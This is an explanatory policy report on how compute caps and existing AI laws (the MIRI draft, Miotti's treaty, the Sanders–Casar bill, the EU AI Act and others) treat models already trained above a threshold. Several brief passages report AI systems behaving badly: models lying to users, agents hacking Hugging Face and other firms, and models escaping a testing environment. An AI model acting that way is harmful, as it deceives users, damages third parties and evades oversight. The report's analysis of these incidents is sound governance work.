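# Grandfathering or rolling back AI models trained above a new compute cap

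## What does a training cap leave undecided about existing models?

A cap on training compute is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a new AI model. Its supporters see it as a way to slow or halt the growth of AI capabilities, since computation is expensive, needs specialised chips and is easier to measure than capability itself. A cap forbids future training runs above the limit, but it does not by itself settle what should happen to models already trained above it. A government could let these over-cap models stay in use (grandfathering), remove them from use (rollback), or adopt one of several arrangements in between.

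### How developers make models, and how to measure the work

A large language model consists of its weights, a file of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the model predicts text well. The file can be copied like any other, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of text. In post-training, developers train the resulting model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. A developer can also train a small model on a larger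 one's outputs, which is called distillation, to give it some of the larger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

A training cap doesn't count the compute used for inference, which is running a trained model to get outputs. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training does. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations and one inference took about 3 × 10¹¹, so a trillion inferences would match the training run. Popular systems do reach such totals, and their cumulative inference compute can exceed their training compute by several orders of magnitude.

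The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. Each company keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can switch its models off. Meta's Llama 3.1 models are open-weight. Meta published the weights for anyone to download, and nobody has a list of the copies.

For a standard language model, a short formula gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

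Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, about two to predict the token (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to work out how to correct the weights afterwards. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those count. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure and rates it as high-precision.

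Many developers publish neither number. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the chips used and the length of the training run, as it did for GPT-4, or from the model's scores on standard tests. When it tried the second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That accuracy is tolerable for charting a trend over decades but poor for deciding whether a particular model exceeds a legal cap, so a government that meant to act against existing models would need the developers' own records.

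### Training, modifying, deploying, possessing

A rule about AI models can forbid training a model, modifying an existing one, deploying it, or possessing its weights. A training cap restricts only training. If a company's existing model took ten times the permitted compute to train, the company can still keep the weights and sell access to the model without breaking the cap, because neither involves training.

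Whether a training cap covers modifications to an existing model depends on which compute the drafters count, since post-training is itself training. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard, with most published estimates covering only the final pre-training run. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends counting only that run, because customers repeatedly fine-tune the same underlying model (post-train it on a narrower set of data) and regulators could hardly re-measure it each time. The European Union's AI Act instead counts everything a developer does to improve a model before deployment. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, took a middle position. It would have treated a large model fine-tuned with 3 × 10²⁵ operations or more as a new model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative.

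A cap's effect on existing models depends heavily on whether fine-tuning is counted alone or added to the original training run. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent as much compute as the original training, though developers have since come to use far more for reinforcement learning. For the large Llama model, 1 per cent is about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, which even a cap of 10²⁴ would allow if fine-tuning were counted alone. If it were added to the original run, the first step would break a cap of 10²⁵, because the original run already exceeded that. Two laws with the same cap could therefore differ on whether the owner of an over-cap model may keep training it. Heim estimated that post-training improves a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

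The AI Act uses its compute figure as a threshold that triggers duties such as testing and reporting. Heim defends thresholds as an easily applied first filter, followed by a closer look at the model. If a legislature turns the figure into a ban and extends it to models already in use, no closer look follows unless the law requires one.

### Six treatments and two further choices

The options for an over-cap model run roughly from mild to severe as follows.

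| Treatment | Further training | Use | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Allowed | Allowed | Owner |
| Use without further training | Forbidden | Allowed | Owner |
| Restricted use | Forbidden or by licence | Approved users or purposes only | Owner |
| Custody | Only with the custodian's consent | Only with the custodian's consent | An outside body, alone or jointly with the owner |
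| Withdrawal | Forbidden | None | Owner |
| Deletion | Impossible | None | Nobody |

The table orders the options by how much use of the model each allows, though an owner might well rank the middle ones differently. Under custody, a lenient custodian could keep the service running for every customer, but the company would lose sole control of its most valuable file. Withdrawal cuts customers off but leaves the file where it was, so a theft or a change of government could quickly bring the model back into use. Only deletion is meant to be final, and even then an owner who keeps the training data and code could train something close to the same model again, with only the cap to prevent it.

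The lower half of the table is largely theoretical for open-weight models. Meta could delete its own copies of Llama and stop offering downloads, but everyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

Whether a government grandfathers existing models or rolls them back, it has to define which models count as existing. It needs a cut-off date, which might be the day the cap is announced, signed or enters into force. It also needs to specify what must have happened by that date: the start of the training run, the end of pre-training, the end of post-training or the release. For a long training run, these events can be months apart. Epoch AI's list of large models includes Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a note that Meta was still training it.

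A model also doesn't always have a single completion date. In a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov infers from recently published data that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pre-training the same model between releases. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, is Fable 5.0 with more training. If the guess is right and a cut-off date fell between the two releases, a regulator would have to decide whether Fable 5.2 was a new model or a modified version of an old one.

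The other choice concerns models that a company has trained but not released. The chart that Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 shows three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), noted that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had disclosed an unreleased OpenAI model two weeks earlier.

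A training cap does not affect models that companies have already trained but not released. If the law grandfathers every model trained by the cut-off date, companies may release these models later, and the public will see capabilities keep rising after the cap. If the law grandfathers only released models, it must also specify whether running a model inside the company counts as deployment. A rollback confined to released models would perversely take the weaker models away from the public while letting companies keep the stronger ones for their own research.

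### Which existing models lie above which cap

When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level would have affected no known existing models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first to pass that level in February 2025. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, 2026), so a legislature that waits a year before adopting a given cap should expect more existing models to exceed it.

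Caps of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would sort some well-known models like this, on Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Caps it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B (open-weight) | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B (open-weight) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | all three |
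| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | all three |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | all three |

Every model in the table exceeds 10²⁴, the cap proposed in a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That cap would also cover mid-sized open-weight models well short of the frontier, such as Qwen-2, at 3 × 10²⁴. At this level, the rules for existing models would affect most of the AI that people now use.

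Fewer models reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but the number is still large. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not rule out. Its list seems to stop around the middle of 2025, so today's number must be higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

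Only a few models have public estimates above 10²⁶. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Some of these estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI used the likely size of the model's predecessors to estimate a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, with the cap in the middle. Epoch AI had projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

This picture changed in December, when Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Better algorithms explain at least a large part of the gap. The companies' accounting does not explain it, because the figure includes post-training, according to a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN reported.

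"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and those could be the models that matter most. Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lying above 10²⁶, and used 3 × 10²⁶, an outsider's guess, as a working figure for Fable 5.0. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities in November. The effect of a 10²⁶ cap therefore depends substantially on whether this one model is above or below it.

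Even if Fable is above the line, a rollback tied to a cap of 10²⁶ would remove Grok-3, a model from early 2025, but leave Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. This is because a given amount of training compute now produces more capability than it used to. McCandlish said that, for regulation, a threshold of 10²⁶ alone may miss capable models, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has instead recommended 10²⁵ as a trigger for oversight of large developers, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models.

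Lowering a cap to 10²⁵ would cover more of the capable models of 2026, but also GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and dozens of others that newer systems have long overtaken. A legislature could avoid this by limiting new training by compute and deciding how to treat each existing model based on what it can do. This is possible because existing models, unlike future ones, can already be examined.

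## What do proposed caps and pauses say about existing models?

Most proposals for a compute cap cover future training in detail and existing models briefly or not at all. What happens to an existing model above the cap then depends on which activities the main ban includes. Drafts published since 2023 range from banning only development to banning possession.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed rule for older models. The researchers, who work at MIRI, want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. The draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban any new training run above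 10²⁴ operations and any post-training run above 10²³. Anyone planning a run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

Article II covers existing models by defining post-training to include "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". An owner could therefore use at most 10²³ operations to train an old model in one run, and could not claim the larger allowance by describing the work as continued pre-training. This would also resolve the difficulty with models that a company keeps training between releases, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Fable, because any training after the agreement took effect would fall under the lower limit.

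MIRI's example agreement implicitly allows people to keep using existing models above the cap, because no article bans running or possessing them. MIRI confirms this in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which says "People are allowed to continue using models created before the agreement", including those above 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that a company had trained but kept for internal use would have the same protection as a public one.

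A limit of 10²³ operations on further training would allow proportionally less for models that took more compute to train. It equals about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute for Qwen-2.5 72B, 0.26 per cent for Llama 3.1-405B and 0.02 per cent for Grok 4. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the Llama model could be trained on about 41 billion more tokens, compared with 15.6 trillion originally. Fine-tuning it using 1 per cent of its original compute would take nearly four times the limit. Owners could still correct faults and adapt a model to narrow tasks, but they could not give a very large one the long reinforcement learning that has produced many recent gains.

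The agreement does not define "created", so it is unclear whether a model halfway through pre-training when the agreement takes effect counts as an existing one. A more serious gap is that the limit applies to each run, with no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse a series of runs above 10²² operations, but smaller runs need no approval, and a hundred of them could total nearly 10²⁴.

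Enforcement would also be weaker for old models than for new ones. The draft requires monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. By the same arithmetic, they would reach 10²³ in about 73 days, so someone with a downloaded open-weight model could, in principle, exceed the post-training limit on unmonitored chips.

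The permission to run old models has conditions too. Larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors would check that the chips were running models and not training them. If the checks could not give enough assurance, Article VII would require the operators to power the chips off, which would stop any service running on them. A state that left the agreement would lose this permission. During its 12 months' notice, it would have to help certify that it would be "unable to develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems", a category that includes systems above the thresholds. It would also have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

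*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version from If Anyone Builds It, has the same two limits and definition of post-training, but is more lenient about approval. A planned run could go ahead if the international agency did not respond to a report of it within 30 days, unless the agency had asked for more time. An overworked agency could therefore let through a good deal of post-training on old models.

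### Why MIRI would leave them in use

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025. The reason they give for letting these models stay in use is that developers have openly released the weights of many of them, so governments cannot stop people from using them, though they can stop large modifications. This is a good reason to allow open-weight models such as Llama, but it does not apply to closed models, which their owners can switch off.

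The case for grandfathering closed models rests on a judgement that they are useful and not yet dangerous. MIRI set its thresholds far below the frontier models of the time, which it believed were not dangerous in the relevant sense. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that any existing model could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. They also expected supervised access to AI chips to attract states to the agreement. They considered it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work.

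Whether MIRI's treatment of existing models is adequate depends largely on when a government adopts it. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on training would not be enough if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or substantially automate AI development. Governments would then have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A government therefore could not rely on a judgement made in 2025 to adopt MIRI's approach, although faster improvement does not prove that AI development has become automatic.

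MIRI wants new models to stay below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous one would take, yet its draft agreement would leave models hundreds of times over the cap in service. Better algorithms would narrow the gap somewhat. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If the agreement took effect in one to two years, as MIRI imagines, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would then match one trained with 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ at the time of writing. Even if progress were several times faster, the strongest AI in lawful use would probably be a grandfathered model. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped dozens of existing ships, as a precedent for a limit below current levels, but its own draft would not require any models to be scrapped.

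### A treaty that bans possession

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a cap of 10²⁴ operations, but it would ban existing models above the cap. Under Article II, states would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the threshold, for both civilian and military purposes. The treaty has no exemption for existing models and no transition period.

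The treaty never orders anyone to destroy a model, unlike a September 2026 call to destroy the leading models' weights. But the effect is much the same, because an owner who may not use, keep or transfer a model can comply only by deleting it. The ban on transfer even seems to prevent owners from giving the weights to the treaty's proposed international agency, although that agency would research highly powerful systems. The treaty sets no deadline for deletion, and it includes no way to check that deletion has happened and no compensation for owners. The closest it comes to a practical procedure is its article on emergencies, under which states would rehearse stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for instance by withdrawing access to it over the internet.

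The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it. GPT-4, already in public use in 2023, exceeds the threshold about twentyfold on Epoch AI's estimate, so the first two states to join would have had two months to end its use on their territory. Miotti also expects the threshold to fall as algorithms improve, with a review at least once a year. In the MIRI draft, a lower threshold would restrict future training but not the use of old models. Under a ban on possession, each reduction would outlaw more existing models, including those trained lawfully under the earlier threshold.

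A cap might not cover some models because of how it defines an operation. Miotti counts single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train large models at 16 bits or fewer. Read literally, this definition would exclude much of those models' compute. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting either the total number of operations in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

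### Rules on development and on running

Other proposals regulate development, so they don't cover models that have already been developed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty, under which development above a compute threshold could continue only if government AI safety institutes judged the risks acceptable. The institutes would set the threshold and examine each model at intervals during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that development was paused.

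The recommendations contain no rule for models trained before the treaty. Their requirement to audit "models above the threshold" could cover such models if read broadly, and the matching security audits of developers would probably cover any company that still held one. But the only remedy for a failed audit is a pause in development, which has little effect on a model that is finished and on sale. An institute that found an old model dangerous could have no power under the treaty to withdraw it.

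Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier proposals, most of which limit development too. A treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge would reserve development above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Llama 3.1-405B exceeds the upper limit but could stay in use.

The campaign group PauseAI proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, combined with other criteria that include capabilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". GPT-4 itself used twice that much compute but does not meet the capability criterion, because it cannot exceed its own abilities. A regulator applying the proposal to existing models would need to know which criterion takes precedence. PauseAI would also make deployment depend on the results of safety tests. If that rule applied to models already in use, the safe ones could stay and the others would be removed.

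A rule about running models applies regardless of when they were trained, unlike a rule about developing them. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes limiting training to 10²⁷ operations and the running of a model to 10²⁰ operations per second. No model in the table of well-known systems above reaches the training limit. The limit on running would apply to all of them, but a model would need the full output of roughly 100,000 H100 chips to reach it, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each. A popular service runs many copies of a model, so how close it came to the limit would depend on whether those copies were counted together.

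*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the advocacy group ControlAI, focuses on what AI systems can do. Its conditions include that no AI should improve other AIs and that none should be able to break out of its environment. There would be little reason to exempt an older model that failed such a condition, since the danger would be the same regardless of when it was trained.

For an existing model, the MIRI draft counts only the compute used after the agreement enters into force. A far stricter rule could count every computation that influenced a model's weights, including the training of any other model whose outputs it learned from. Any fine-tuning of an over-cap model would then break the cap. A small model distilled from an over-cap one would also be illegal, because the larger model's training compute would count toward its total. But AI-written text is now common on the internet, so almost any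 new model learns something from over-cap ones. Without an exception for incidental exposure, the rule would forbid nearly all training on recent web pages.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. The bill sorts models by capability instead of compute. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to release an advanced system to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

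Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes no rule on whether models already on sale would need this approval. But two of the department's duties would make sense only for models that exist. It would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence".

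Supervised removal differs from the six treatments described earlier because the owner would keep using the model in altered form. Altering a model's abilities generally takes more training, so the pause on advanced development would need an exception for this work, but the summary doesn't include one.

Supervised destruction would apply to any model that meets the summary's definition of superintelligence. That definition broadly covers systems with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, described the test as exceeding human ability, which is a higher bar. The summary's definition also includes a system that "can easily be modified" to reach that level, so an existing model could qualify for destruction if fine-tuning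 might get it there.

Critics object most to a different part of the bill, its ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic." Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that the text defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including deployment inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

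Reason argued that this would outlaw the models that leading companies have today, citing the sponsors' announcement of the bill. In it, they stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait. In an earlier announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar complained of existing "AI models so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and urged Congress to ban such systems immediately.

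Judging by the wording that Reason quotes, the critics seem to be right about the leading general-purpose models. The trait of deceiving humans might be enough on its own, since Scher and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that current models lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with the critics' reading because a program that only reads medical scans would have none of the traits.

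If possessing such a model is an offence, the duty to supervise the removal of capabilities is hard to apply, because the owner would be breaking the law during the removal unless the department allowed time for it. This matters because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason reported that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A ban on possession could also apply to private individuals who had downloaded a capable open-weight model.

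The bill is unlikely to pass in this form. Cappelletti reported that it had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a law might restrict existing models much less. It could forbid companies to use them for AI research but allow all other uses.

The table matches each proposal with the closest treatment described earlier. If a draft has no explicit rule for existing models, the entry follows from its general prohibitions.

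| Proposal | Limit | Effect on existing models | Nearest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁴ for training, 10²³ for post-training | Use allowed under chip monitoring, with a little further training | Between free use and use without further training |
| Miotti's treaty | 10²⁴ | Use, transfer and possession all banned | Deletion |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Set by safety institutes | Possible audits, but no power to withdraw a finished model | Free use |
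| PauseAI | 10²⁵, with other criteria | Deployment depends on safety tests, if these apply to old models | Free use or withdrawal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ for training, 10²⁰ per second for running | Use allowed up to the speed limit | Restricted use |
| *A Narrow Path* | Conditions on capability | Depends on what the model can do | Free use or withdrawal |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Definitions based on capability | Removal of dangerous capabilities, destruction of superintelligence, ban on possessing models with precursor traits | Alteration or deletion |

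## How do AI laws already in force treat older models?

The main AI laws now in force set requirements for models or their developers. None bans models above a given size, so no legislature has yet had to decide whether a model above a cap may stay in use. But legislators have had to decide when new requirements should apply to models already on sale, and the European Union has the most detailed rules on this.

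### Deadlines in the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, from an AI system, which is a finished product built around a model. Some systems are "high-risk", such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. The transition rules are in Article 111, which the EU amended in July 2026. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording side by side. The amended dates are as follows.

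| Already on the EU market | Before | Duty to comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk system | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk system in a regulated product | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk system meant for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
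| Part of the EU's own large databases, such as those for borders and visas | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| System that generates text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, for marking its output as artificial |

General-purpose models therefore get a delay of at most two years, while a high-risk system sold to private firms can stay exempt as long as its design doesn't change. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets a manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit before the date keep selling others of the same type and model without further certification.

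The cut-off for exempting high-risk systems is the date the rules for them start to apply. That date was 2 August 2026 until the amendment postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement also extended the exemption to every system released during the delay. If a legislature tied the cut-off for a training cap to the cap's starting date, postponing the cap could likewise exempt more models.

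A general-purpose model qualifies for the later deadline if its developer released it in the EU before 2 August 2025, as happened with GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3. A model that had finished training by that date but was released afterwards does not qualify. Under the interpretation in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), running a model inside the company can also count as release if the work is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. Internal research would probably not count.

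The exemption for high-risk systems does not extend to Article 5 of the Act, which bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, even in systems that were already on the market. These bans have applied since February 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date for two more, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on realistic intimate images of people who have not consented.

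### What owners need not redo

Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained them, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

Some of this is hard to do for a model that already exists. A developer may have kept poor records of its data, and it cannot retroactively honor a publisher's refusal to let its text be used. The European Commission accepts that developers of older models need not retrain them, or make them "unlearn" particular data, where past actions cannot be undone. The same allowance applies where information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve. The developer must use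 its copyright policy and data summary to disclose and justify each gap.

This allowance mainly concerns data and copyright. It does not permanently exempt developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations from the duty to reduce systemic risk. From August 2027, that duty applies to GPT-4 just as it does to new models.

### When more training makes a new model

Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it after its large pre-training run, and only a new large pre-training run produces a new one. Another company that modifies the model becomes legally responsible for the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the change as indicatively significant if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know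 or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

Suppose a company trained an open-weight model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and released it in the EU in February 2025. One third of that compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The legal result of further work on the model in 2026 depends on who does it.

| Work done in 2026 | Result | When the general-purpose duties apply |
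|---|---|---|
| Original developer adds 2 × 10²⁵ of post-training | Same model | By 2 August 2027 |
| Original developer does a new large pre-training run | New model | On release |
| Another company adds 2 × 10²⁵ | That company is responsible for the modified version | On release, limited to the modification |
| Another company adds 10²⁴ | No new responsible company | By 2 August 2027, for the original developer |

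In the first case, the developer has increased the model's training compute by half and still has until August 2027 to produce the documentation, copyright policy, data summary and risk assessment. Some other duties apply sooner. The prohibitions in Article 5 already applied when the model was released, and if the developer already ran a chatbot on the model before August 2026, it had to start marking the chatbot's output by 2 December 2026. In the third case, the outside company would have to notify the Commission and assess the systemic risk of its version, because the original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

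The first row is the least certain. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), a law firm's analysis, found that the guidelines support an argument for keeping the later deadline but do not settle it. Earlier working documents also applied the one-third test to original developers, but the Commission dropped that. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, and a court might give more weight than the Commission has to the Act's preamble, which refers to fine-tuning models "into new models".

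The EU's definition would be far too generous for a training cap. The MIRI draft agreement allows 10²³ operations of further training per run on an old model, and the developer in the example used 200 times that. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep pre-training one model between releases, as Nesov suspects, they could argue that each release is part of the first model's life. This matters little under the AI Act, since the grace period ends in 2027 anyway. But if a cap permanently exempted old models, their owners could use the same argument to keep training them indefinitely.

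### The power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out its powers. The Commission can demand information (Article 91), test a model or have it tested (Article 92), and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Under Article 93 it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

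In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply, while recall covers products that customers already have. For a closed model, both mean cutting off access in the EU. The company can still sell the model elsewhere, so even the harshest order under Article 93 only removes the model from the EU market and does not require its deletion.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act has no exemption for older models. But before August 2027, the Commission could hardly recall one for breaching duties its developer does not yet have. It would have to argue that the model itself is dangerous, and the developer would probably contest that in court.

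The Commission has apparently not used the power so far. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent more than 30 companies its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with outside websites and software, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

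No formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic had opened by 6 December. Stanciuc, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), reported that probes could open that month over agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Euronews, in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it covers only models on the market, the recall power would not apply to unreleased models.

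### American states, South Korea and China

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no clause like Article 111, but some of its duties don't apply to older models because of what triggers them. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so a model like Grok-3 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it. The duty to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, applies regardless of the model's age. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

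New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and resemble California's law. New York shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. Both laws place their main duties on the company, so a large developer with an old model in service would probably have to include that model in its framework and, in Illinois, show it to the auditor. Neither law requires the developer to take the model off the market because of its size.

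South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on operators of AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10²⁶ operations, if the systems also meet further criteria on how advanced and consequential they are. Operators must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, which they could also do for a model released years ago. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. This grace period applies to old and new models alike, whereas the EU gives its two-year grace period only to old ones.

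China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, regulate services offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a registered algorithm, regardless of when its developer trained the model. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to a limited group in March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, after the government approved it. The measures do not cover companies that use a model only internally. If a public service produces illegal content, the provider must correct the fault, for instance by training the model further. An earlier draft set a three-month deadline for this, but the final text dropped it. A strict training cap would need an exception for such corrections.

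### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

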